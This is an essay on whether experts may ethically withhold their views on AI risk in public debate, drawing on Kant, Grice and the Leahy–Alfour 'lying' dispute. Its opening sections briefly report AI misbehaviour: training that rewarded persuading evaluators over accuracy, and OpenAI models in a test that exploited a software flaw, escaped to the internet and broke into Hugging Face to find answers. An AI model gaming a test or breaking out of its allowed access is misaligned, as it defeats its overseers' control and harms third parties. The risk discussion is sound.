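# The ethics of withholding one's own view in public debates about AI risk

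## What does it mean to withhold a view on AI risk?

The public debate about AI risk concerns whether artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and what governments and companies should do about it. Many people who know the subject well have joined the debate, but others have made up their minds and say nothing in public. One researcher may think that governments should halt the development of more capable AI, but tell only friends. Another may think the danger is overblown, but keep quiet because everyone at work takes it seriously. Whether such silence is permissible is an ethical question. Doctors, civil servants and scientists have long faced the same question in other settings, where they have had to decide which of their views they are obliged to share with the public.

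Here, an expert is anyone whose training or work gives them better grounds than most people for judging what AI systems can do, how they might fail, or which policies could control them. This includes university computer scientists, policy analysts, and staff at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. An expert's considered view is the position they hold after weighing the matter, not a passing impression or their employer's line. They withhold that view when they don't state it in a debate where they could. An expert who is still undecided has no conclusion to withhold, but can still hide that they are undecided.

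### Why some experts fear the worst

Experts generally worry about two routes to catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published that February, describes loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the access and opportunity to do so.

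The propensity needs explaining, since hardly anyone would build it in on purpose. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well, and nobody can read a goal off the weights afterwards, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training can therefore teach a system something slightly different from what the engineers wanted. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same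 spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Such a flawed goal is harmless in a game. The fear is about a system much more capable than any human that has a similarly flawed goal and is skilled enough to resist correction. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. They think such a system might kill everyone deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They also expect that AI systems able to do AI research could shorten the time for noticing the problem to a few months or years.

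In February 2026 the consensus was that existing systems fell well short of this, mainly because they could not work on their own for long. They have since come somewhat closer. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that during an internal OpenAI test, models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might host the answers to the test.

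In a 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts considered a narrower event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

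Individual estimates vary much more widely. Axios reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that when Anthropic researchers voiced such fears in public in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates 10 to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

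Hinton's remark matters for the ethics because an expert who keeps quiet about extinction, unlike a doctor who hides a test result, is usually withholding a judgement that equally informed people would dispute, together with the reasons for it. This difference may weaken the public's claim to hear the expert's view. But it may also strengthen that claim, because where nobody can measure the risk, the judgements of informed people are most of what the public has to go on.

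### Pauses, bans and the main positions

A pause halts the development of more capable AI for a set time or until stated conditions are met, while a ban prohibits it with no set end. Either could be national or international, and the difference is large. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Their draft treaty shows roughly what an enforced international halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, which is slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition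 would also restrict research into better algorithms. The drafters admit that these measures would mean giving up real benefits and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for them does not exist.

They want a halt as soon as governments can arrange one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

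Other experts want to be able to stop, but would decide later whether to do so. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them would go further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive.

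Some people take the risk seriously but oppose a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that safe AI is possible. But he wants development to slow down, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safety was impossible, so opposing a pause is not sharply distinct from favouring a conditional one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy writer Dean Ball as thinking that preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and that this would be worse.

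Finally, some experts doubt that the danger is real. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. A person can keep any of these positions private, and the ethics of doing so should not depend on which position it is.

### The statements experts could sign

Since 2023, campaigners have given experts several chances to declare their views on AI risk by signing a short text. The first large one was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter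 stated that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general. It had 27,565 signatures by early May.

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* that same month. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and names no policy. The organisers explained in a short preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts shared this concern, meaning that everyone would know it, everyone would know that everyone knew it, and so on. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

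On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a third text. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the preamble describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. Signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says it is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Strictly, the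 text describes a pause, since it sets conditions for ending the prohibition, but the pause covers only one kind of AI and the conditions are demanding enough that it might never end.

The March letter called for a specific immediate action, the extinction statement ranked a problem, and the 2025 statement would forbid something nobody had yet built. Someone who takes the risk seriously but opposes any pause could sign only the extinction statement. The lab chiefs did roughly that. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executive of every US frontier lab and that none signed.

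A signature on a public statement is only a rough guide to what the signer thinks. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed the 2026 employees' statement while calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He thought a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. In the discussion under Tegmark's post, an OpenAI employee explained that he would not sign the 2025 statement because its terms were vague and a prohibition would push development into secrecy. He did not withhold a view, since he disagreed openly and gave his reasons. Tegmark also mentions someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences. That person did withhold a view, unless they expressed it in some other way.

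*Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, an essay co-written by Ishual on the forum LessWrong, describes a third group. Its writers had circulated a statement in favour of banning superintelligence, and some researchers who agreed with it declined to sign. Some disliked the wording, while others did not want to put themselves forward or wanted to save the safety community's limited political capital for later. A researcher who objects only to the wording can still publish the same view in better words, so the wording does not explain their silence if they never do.

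### Two researchers and five choices

Petra, an invented AI safety researcher, thinks an enforced international pause would be better than the present race between companies and countries, but she is sure it will not happen. A legislative committee invites her to testify on a modest transparency bill that would make developers of powerful models adopt a testing policy and publish how they look for serious risks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* covers an opinion piece in which Amodei proposed much the same for the whole United States. Petra supports the bill, but she worries that if she mentions a pause, the members will take her for an extremist and that will hurt the bill's chances.

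People much like her exist. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance* wrote that a ban on superintelligence seems nice in theory but is not "remotely politically tractable", and that they would sooner advocate policies with a better chance. (The commenter at least said so on a public forum, which Petra has not done.)

At the hearing she can do one of five things:

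1. She can volunteer her view: she backs the bill, would prefer a pause, and does not expect one.
2. She can stay silent unasked. She talks about the bill, nobody raises a pause, and she goes home.
3. She can decline to answer when asked. A member wants to know whether AI development should stop, and she replies that she would rather keep to the bill.
4. She can state only part of her view. To the same question she answers that a pause is not going to happen and that the bill is a useful step.
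5. She can state something false, and tell the member that she does not favour a pause.

She gives the committee her considered view only in the first option and withholds it in the other four. Those four affect the committee differently. Members who hear her decline to answer know that she is withholding something, while those who hear the partial answer will probably conclude that she thinks a pause is a bad idea, even though everything she said was true. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is deceptive, and about whether silence alone ever could be.

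Simon is in the opposite position. He works at an organisation that exists to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and after some years he has concluded that his colleagues greatly overstate that risk. His friends, his manager and the people who fund his work all think otherwise. A journalist interviews him about the same transparency bill, which he supports because it would protect consumers. He too can volunteer what he thinks, say nothing about extinction unless it comes up, or decline the question when it does. He can also offer a partial truth, such as that even a small chance of extinction deserves study, or lie and say that he shares his colleagues' alarm.

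Simon's case is a useful check on intuitions about Petra because the same reasons apply to both. If she has to tell the committee what she thinks because the public question is grave, he has to tell the journalist, and if the wish to stay useful excuses her, it excuses him too. Readers who fear AI may nevertheless feel that she has to speak and that he might as well keep his doubts to himself, while readers who find the fear silly may feel the reverse.

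### Results and duties

Under consequentialism, an act is right or wrong because of its results. Petra should therefore pick whichever option leads to the best outcome, and silence is wrong only when it does more harm than speaking would. Suppose, for illustration, that speaking candidly would cut the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 30%, and that a pause would do a thousand times as much good as the bill. Speaking up is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. If a pause would do only ten times as much good as the bill, speaking up has to raise its chance by more than one percentage point. Petra cannot measure changes of either size, and because speaking up would be awkward, she has an obvious motive to favour the estimate that justifies silence.

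Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is a family of moral theories holding that people must do some things and must not do others, whatever the results. Immanuel Kant's theory is the best known. On this view, a person who has made a promise ought to keep it even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, because the promise gave someone a claim on them. At the hearing, a deontologist would ask what Petra owes the people in front of her. Does the committee have a claim to her whole opinion, or only to true answers about the bill? Has she promised anyone discretion? Would any of her five options wrong her listeners even if it helped to pass a good law? Deontology does not by itself require her to speak. She can keep a rule against lying by saying nothing, and a duty to volunteer her view would need some further ground, such as her expertise, the committee's reliance on her, or the number of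 lives she believes to be at stake.

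## Is silence about one's own view a kind of lying?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. Both worked at Conjecture, an AI company, and wanted an immediate stop to all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of the people they accused had said nothing false but had kept quiet about what they wanted, much as Petra considers doing at her hearing.

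### The charge

Leahy and Alfour had heard many people argue that stopping AGI progress would be great but is infeasible, so it makes more sense to push for something feasible. These people believed that anyone who called for a stop would lose credibility on the feasible proposal, because a stop lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable to propose at a given time. They concluded that it is best to be tactical about what one says, while avoiding outright lies.

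Leahy and Alfour consider such silence lying. They define lying to include hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels. They say many people in the community privately believe that a saner world would have stopped AGI progress by now, and that continuing brings a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. In public these people talk far more about responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits itself to tests and safeguards as its models become more capable. As a result, others have repeatedly told Leahy and Alfour that most safety experts disagree with them and see an acceptable way to continue. The silence has predictably produced a false belief, so by their definition the silent experts have lied. Leahy and Alfour add that the silence gains these experts influence, which makes it "lying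 for personal gain". They want a norm of stating one's true beliefs about grave matters in public, even when honesty seems to raise the odds of disaster.

Many commenters disputed the facts. Leahy and Alfour had called the silence of Paul Christiano, a researcher closely associated with the scaling policies, the loudest. Christiano replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this seemed costly and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter doubted that the accused held the belief they were said to be hiding. This commenter argued that many of them thought regulation short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, and that the right kind of pause was a hard technical question, since halting chip production might achieve much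 more than halting the training of larger models.

The objection that these people may not hold the view at all is serious, because nobody can hide a view they don't have. Leahy and Alfour rely on private conversations that they do not quote, and a remark that it would be great if AGI progress stopped may express a wish rather than a considered view about policy. But Leahy and Alfour did not invent the pattern. One commenter volunteered that they would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for fifty years, but saw no great need for everyone to say such things in public.

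### Is "lying" the right word?

Other commenters objected to the definition. A colleague of Christiano's wrote that most people would not call this kind of hiding "lying", and that using the word leads people to disapprove of it as they would of worse behaviour. Another pointed out that Leahy and Alfour assume people should volunteer their beliefs, which their opponents dispute, and then call failures to do so lies. A third offered their weekly iron supplements as a counterexample. They don't mention taking them, so people predictably and falsely believe the commenter takes none, and if that counts as lying, everyone lies all day.

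Even some people sympathetic to the criticism disliked calling silence lying. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with habryka, OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, agreed that people who leave their beliefs unstated make it harder for others to be honest, but said that the lying and cowardice frames "feel off".

In a follow-up, Alfour replied to some readers who had told him that the phrase "lies of omission" itself shows that omissions are not lies, since ordinary lies need no such label. He thought this was quibbling. By a lie he meant "anti-information", something a person communicates that predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about what the person believes. This includes omission, misdirection and even honest mistakes, if they are predictable enough. For example, he describes a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines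 in a row, each time promising that the next was certain, and he calls the fifth promise a lie. He also thinks that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is, and that people may lie to protect their private lives. But he wants extremely high standards on the risk of extinction.

The follow-up makes the position more consistent, but when Alfour says that someone lied, he no longer means that they intended to mislead anyone, which is what most people will hear. One reader also asked who has to be able to predict the error. It can't be the speaker, because Alfour allows accidental lies, and it can't be the hearers, because they would discount what they heard. In a 2026 comment under his *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour instead wrote that many people consider it "bad and dishonest" to work at an AI policy organisation, believe in extinction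 risk and not make that belief abundantly clear. "Dishonest" is easier to defend than "lied". Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, argues that ethicists have focused so much on the contrast between lying and merely misleading that they have overlooked dishonest speech as a category of its own.

### What philosophers count as lying and deceiving

The traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it, is that to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. This sets four conditions:

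- the speaker makes a statement;
- the speaker believes it is false;
- the speaker addresses it to another person;
- the speaker intends that person to believe it.

A true statement can still be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

Silence normally fails the first condition for lying, which is to make a statement, unless it works as an agreed signal. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as the answer "no" and held him guilty of perjury. Some writers define lying more widely. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information as lying, but only if the person intends to deceive. Others, such as the philosopher Roy Sorensen, don't require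 that intention and define lying as asserting what one does not believe, but silence usually asserts nothing. Leahy and Alfour require neither a statement nor an intention to deceive, so their definition is much broader than Ekman's or Sorensen's.

Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a statement. On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, which a person can do by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried or by staying silent. Deception does have to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. So the better question about Petra is whether her silence could deceive the committee.

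In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished causing a false belief from allowing one. Suppose a colleague reads that your chief executive resigned for health reasons, and you know that the board forced him out for mismanaging funds. You caused the false belief if you planted the story, and allowed it if you only read the story and kept quiet. Chisholm and Feehan call both deception. They also count keeping someone from a true belief as deception, and they think people can deceive without intending to. Leahy and Alfour would therefore have had some philosophical support if they had written "deceiving" instead of "lying".

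Many philosophers think that Chisholm and Feehan define deception too broadly. A committee that doesn't know what Petra thinks about a pause is ignorant of her view, but it isn't mistaken about it, as it would be if it believed she opposed one. Reticence leaves others ignorant of one's view without giving them a false belief about it. If that counts as deception, then nearly everyone deceives nearly everyone, and calling something deception is no longer an objection to it.

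### How people hear what nobody said

Ignorance easily turns into error, because people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people in a conversation normally expect each other to follow certain maxims, such as being relevant, saying what they believe is true, and giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires but no more. Listeners use these expectations to work out implicatures, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words.

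In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino last night. John assumes that her reply is relevant to his question, so he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Mary hasn't lied to John, but she has deceived him as thoroughly as if she had.

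Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies* (2018), uses Grice's maxims to separate two kinds of not telling. Suppose A is talking to B and doesn't mention something that A believes and thinks B does not. If A considers the information irrelevant to the purpose of the conversation, Mahon calls this reticence, a narrower use of the word than the one above. If A considers it relevant, A is keeping a secret. A passenger who doesn't mention their inoperable tumour to the stranger in the next seat is reticent, but they may be keeping a secret if they don't mention it when talking to their children. Neither reticence nor keeping a secret is deception as long as A does not intend B to believe anything false.

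Most philosophers hold that lies need a justification but secrets generally don't. Mahon argues that secrets need one too, though a weaker one. He argues that if I withhold something relevant that I would want you to tell me if our places were reversed, I treat you as less deserving of information than I am, simply because I am me. Kant's argument against lying inspired this one, although Kant himself defended keeping secrets. Mahon accepts that good justifications are common, as with surprise parties, anonymous peer review and the secret ballot, but he holds that somebody still has to supply them.

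Mahon presents this conclusion only as arguable, and it is hard to apply to political opinions, since citizens may keep their votes to themselves without explaining why. An expert witness, however, is at the hearing because the committee wants her judgement. If Mahon is right, Petra needs a reason for withholding a relevant opinion even if nobody ends up deceived. He has shown at most that she can't defend her silence just by pointing out that she told no lies, which leaves open whether she has a good enough reason.

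### Foreseeing an error and intending it

A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain but does not intend it, and would be glad if the patient felt none, whereas a torturer needs the pain. We can apply this distinction to silent experts by asking whether their plan would still work if their listeners did not form the false belief.

A researcher who favours a pause might publish only technical papers. Some readers will assume that someone so busy improving AI systems must be happy with the pace of development. The researcher can foresee this mistake, but gains nothing from it and would gladly correct anyone who asked. An adviser who follows the reasoning that Leahy and Alfour describe, however, stays silent about wanting a pause so that officials will listen to a modest proposal. Officials who have never thought about a pause may listen simply because the proposal is good, and then the plan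 works as long as they don't know the adviser's view. But if an official distrusts people who want a pause and listens because the adviser doesn't seem to be one of them, the adviser is knowingly relying on the official's false belief.

Leahy and Alfour put the researcher and the adviser in one category, since both predictably leave people with false beliefs. Their reason is that the public is equally misinformed in both cases, and people are poor judges of their own motives, so a rule that mentions intention gives everyone an excuse. But their definition also covers people who have done nothing dishonest. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. If Steffi could have predicted the mix-up, she was careless, but it would be odd to call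 her a liar.

Carelessness can be a serious fault when the subject is human extinction. But an expert who misled people through carelessness has every reason to correct the misunderstanding after learning of it, whereas a deceiver has a reason to leave it alone. How experts respond to being misread is therefore better evidence of their intentions than what they say about those intentions.

Leahy and Alfour make the same unsupported inference when they write of "personal gain". As one commenter objected, an action can benefit the person who takes it without being done for that benefit. If someone earned a million dollars by taking the first step towards saving the world, they would not necessarily have taken it for the money. Experts whose tact wins them influence may likewise want the influence, or may only want a good law.

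### A test for deceptive silence

Mahon quotes Thomas Carson as holding that withholding information can amount to deception if there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. According to the extract *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, withholding deceives when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion, and someone who deceives deliberately must want that to happen. Together, these two philosophers' accounts suggest that silence about one's own view deceives when hearers reasonably expect the speaker to disclose it, they draw a false conclusion from the silence, and the speaker relies on that conclusion.

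Each condition excludes a case that Leahy and Alfour's definition includes. Nobody expects a stranger to mention taking iron supplements, so not mentioning them deceives no one in the relevant sense. Listeners who notice that they don't know the speaker's opinion lack information but haven't drawn a false conclusion. The researcher with the technical papers doesn't rely on what readers assume.

A speaker can rely on a false conclusion without having planned for anyone to draw it. Suppose Petra says nothing about a pause in AI development, without meaning to mislead anyone, and later hears that a committee member has been praising her as the sensible expert who doesn't want one. If she then uses this reputation to get a meeting, she is relying on the error, and her silence becomes deceptive even though it wasn't at first.

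The test does not give the same result for everyone Leahy and Alfour accused. They have some evidence of a false conclusion, since people kept telling them that most safety experts opposed stopping. It is less clear that anyone could reasonably expect supporters of scaling policies to add that they would prefer a halt. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's Effective Altruism Forum post compared these supporters to a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but argues for $15 because it can pass. The commenter thought this isn't dishonest unless the campaigner is dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20. The comparison is a weaker defense than it looks, because fewer people know that someone who helps an AI company write its safety policy might rather see the company stop than know that campaigners ask for what they can get. Leahy and Alfour could not observe whether any particular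 person relied on the error.

### Petra and Simon under the test

If Petra volunteers her view, she withholds nothing and there is nothing to test.

If Petra stays silent and nobody asks, she probably deceives no one. The hearing is about a transparency bill, and supporting it does not imply that she wants nothing more. But suppose another witness says that no serious researcher favours a pause, and the chair looks along the table to see whether anyone disagrees. The members would expect Petra to speak up if she disagreed. Her silence would work almost like the juror's lowered hand, and if she counted on them to take it for agreement, she would be deceiving them.

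Simon's silence is more likely to mislead than hers, because people will infer his opinion from his employer's purpose. A journalist who interviews someone from an organisation that exists to prevent extinction from AI will assume he is worried about extinction, and so will her readers. If he talks only about consumer protection, they are likely to keep that assumption. Whether he deceives them depends on whether he uses it, for instance by letting the journalist present his support for the bill as another warning from a worried expert. His funders may be in a worse position, since he depends on their belief that he shares their fears. The two cases differ because of what each audience already assumes, not because of who is right about AI. A safety researcher at a company whose leaders oppose a pause could have the same problem as Simon while holding the opposite view.

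Openly refusing to answer is the safest way to withhold a view. The members may guess at Petra's opinion and get it wrong, but she has given them no reason to think they know it. The same is true of Simon if he declines to answer the journalist's question.

Saying "I don't know" differs from silence because it is a statement that can be false. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, appeared before a US Senate committee that asked its witnesses what risk artificial general intelligence poses and how likely it was to matter soon. He replied that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then recommended measures such as third-party tests and audits. In the discussion under Leahy and Alfour's post, Eli Tyre called the answer misleading at best if Matheny held the beliefs Tyre expected of him, but hesitated to call it a lie. Another commenter read it as "hiding"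 rather than lying, though two witnesses before Matheny had played down apocalyptic risks and many people would have contradicted them. A third thought he was answering a question about timing. None of them could say what Matheny believed, and nobody can settle the case without knowing that. An expert can be honestly unsure how large a risk is, but one who says "I don't know" to avoid giving a considered view is saying something false, not just withholding that view.

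Petra would meet all four conditions for lying if she told the committee that she does not favour a pause. So would Simon if he said that he shares his colleagues' alarm.

### Why the half-statement is the hard case

Suppose a member asks Petra what should be done about AI, and she answers, "I support this bill." She does support it, so she has not lied. But because an expert has answered their question, the members have no reason to notice that anything is missing, and they will assume she has told them roughly what she thinks. She is tempted to give a fuller answer, that a pause isn't going to happen and the bill is a useful step. This would leave the same impression, because it addresses whether a pause is likely but not whether it would be good, and most hearers will not separate the two.

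The question is difficult partly because it has more than one meaning. If the member means "What should this committee do this session?", then "I support this bill" is a complete answer, since Petra is sure that no pause is available. If the member means "What would be best?", the answer is about as incomplete as Mary's remark about mononucleosis. Politicians use "should" in both senses, often without deciding between them. Petra may not know which one the member has in mind, and a witness could answer the narrower question in good faith.

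Whether her answer was deceptive depends partly on why she chose it. Refusing to answer would have kept her view private just as well. If she preferred the half-statement, it was probably because a refusal would have shown the members that she was holding something back. In that case she wanted them to think they had heard everything, and her answer meets the test for deception, because they expected her view and wrongly concluded that they had it, and she relied on that. If she simply took the question to be about the bill, she misled them at most by accident.

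Simon believes that even a small chance of extinction deserves study, and saying so would be a good answer if the journalist had asked whether such research is worth funding. But as an answer to whether he fears extinction, it makes him sound as if he is worried and choosing his words carefully.

Tyre describes a related habit among people who work on AI policy. They argue for regulation on the ground that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, though they worry more about AI systems taking over. He does not consider this a lie, because they believe the danger they cite is real and people in politics leave out many of their beliefs. He would call it a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they think. By the traditional definition, that would be a deception but not a lie, unless they stated something they believed false.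 Tyre based his account on conversations with a number of policy staff while evaluating grants, and he stressed that he was far from the work himself.

Some philosophers think that misleading people with true statements is as bad as lying to them. Chisholm and Feehan disagreed, arguing in a passage quoted in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery* that asserting something gives the hearer a right to expect that the speaker believes it, so a lie, unlike other intended deceptions, is "a breach of faith". Petra doesn't commit that breach, because she believes what she says. But by replying to a direct question, she also invites the member to treat her reply as an answer, and if she intends it to avoid the question, she abuses a similar trust.

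She can avoid this by adding one sentence: "It's less than I would like, but I hope you pass it." The members then won't conclude that the bill is all she wants, and they can ask what else she has in mind. They could also ask after a half-statement, but only if they suspected she had left something out.

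## Does duty-based ethics permit silence on a grave public matter?

If Petra owes the committee her opinion of a pause, she could do wrong by keeping quiet even if she deceives nobody. Kant forbade every lie, but he did not conclude that ethics must be just as strict about telling the whole truth. Anderson-Gold (2010), in *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant*, notes that many readers have inferred that Kantian ethics requires this.

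### Why Kant allowed silence

In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie*, Kant called truthfulness in all declarations a "sacred unconditional command of reason". He applied this to a householder whose friend is hiding from a murderer, and held that the householder may not lie when the murderer asks whether the friend is at home. As Timmermann (2025) explains in his *Introduction* to a study of the essay, Kant stipulated that the householder cannot avoid saying yes or no. The householder must be truthful if he has to speak, but he has no duty to volunteer where his friend is.

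Kant's reasons for banning lies explain why the ban doesn't cover silence. In the 1797 essay, he argued that lies make declarations in general unreliable, and with them every duty that rests on a contract. Elsewhere he argued that liars degrade themselves by using speech against its natural purpose of communicating thought. Neither reason applies to people who say nothing, since they declare nothing and don't misuse speech.

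*Sincerity and Kant's Inner Religion* (Tutt, 2010) quotes a footnote in which Kant separated sincerity, saying only what is truthful, from extreme candour, saying the whole truth one knows. He thought we must be able to demand sincerity of everyone, but admitted with regret that such candour is not found in human nature. In a 1766 letter quoted in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* (Mahon, 2003), he similarly wrote that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but "I shall never say anything I do not believe."

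Kant later had to apply the distinction between silence and lying to himself. In 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II threatened to punish him for any further writing on religion, and Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to give up lecturing and publishing on the subject. After the king died in 1797, Kant returned to the subject, explaining that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would lapse at the king's death. Sorensen and Proops, in *Kant and the King*, argue that the phrase did not limit the promise in this way and that Kant had therefore made a lying promise. Their charge depends on the promise, so it would not apply if Kant had simply stopped publishing on religion.

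Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger contemporary of Kant's, was much stricter. As Sorensen and Proops describe his view, everyone has a duty to help perfect everyone else, and because errors impair people's freedom, this includes a duty to communicate. Fichte even counted it as a lie to leave uncorrected an error that one did not cause. He would presumably expect Petra to correct any member who thought she opposed a pause, however the member came to think so. Kant rejected the duty to perfect others because he thought a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own idea of duty, which nobody else can do for them. This is a good reply to people who want to improve others, but it is weaker against people who only want to inform them, since a legislator who learns what Petra thinks still makes up her own mind, with more information.

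### What Maria von Herbert kept back

Kant discussed reticence most directly in a letter to Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied his philosophy closely. She had written to him in despair in August 1791, after losing the love of a man she adored by confessing to him a "long drawn out lie". Kant's draft reply distinguished reticence from dishonesty. A reticent person says what is true but not the whole truth, while a dishonest person says something they know to be false. Kant wrote that we can't expect complete frankness, because everyone fears that others would despise them if they revealed everything. He took Herbert at her word that she had lied, and told her that the man's indignation was justified.

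Maria von Herbert's next letter to Kant, in January 1793, suggests that he had misread her case. She described the lie as "keeping something back" out of consideration for the friendship. A mutual friend told Kant that she had told her new lover about an earlier one. By Kant's own distinction between reticence and lying, she may only have been reticent, yet the man seems to have been thoroughly deceived.

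In *Duty and Desolation*, Langton (1992) uses the letters to argue that the distinction between lying and reticence does not follow from Kant's principles. She starts from his rule that we must never treat people merely as means. On her reading, I treat you merely as a means when I make it impossible for you to agree to what I am doing to you. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it does this, because the lender has agreed to a loan but is in fact making a gift, and cannot agree to a gift without knowing about it.

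Langton then imagines baking a cake with her friend Dora, an excellent cook who is happy to help. Langton secretly plans to serve the cake at a dinner where she will try to seduce Dora's boyfriend, Otto. Dora has agreed to help make a cake, but not to help with the seduction. Langton doesn't need to lie to her, and silence is safer because saying she has no designs on Otto would make Dora suspicious. Langton concludes that what matters is whether one deceives people and so uses them, not whether one's sentences are true.

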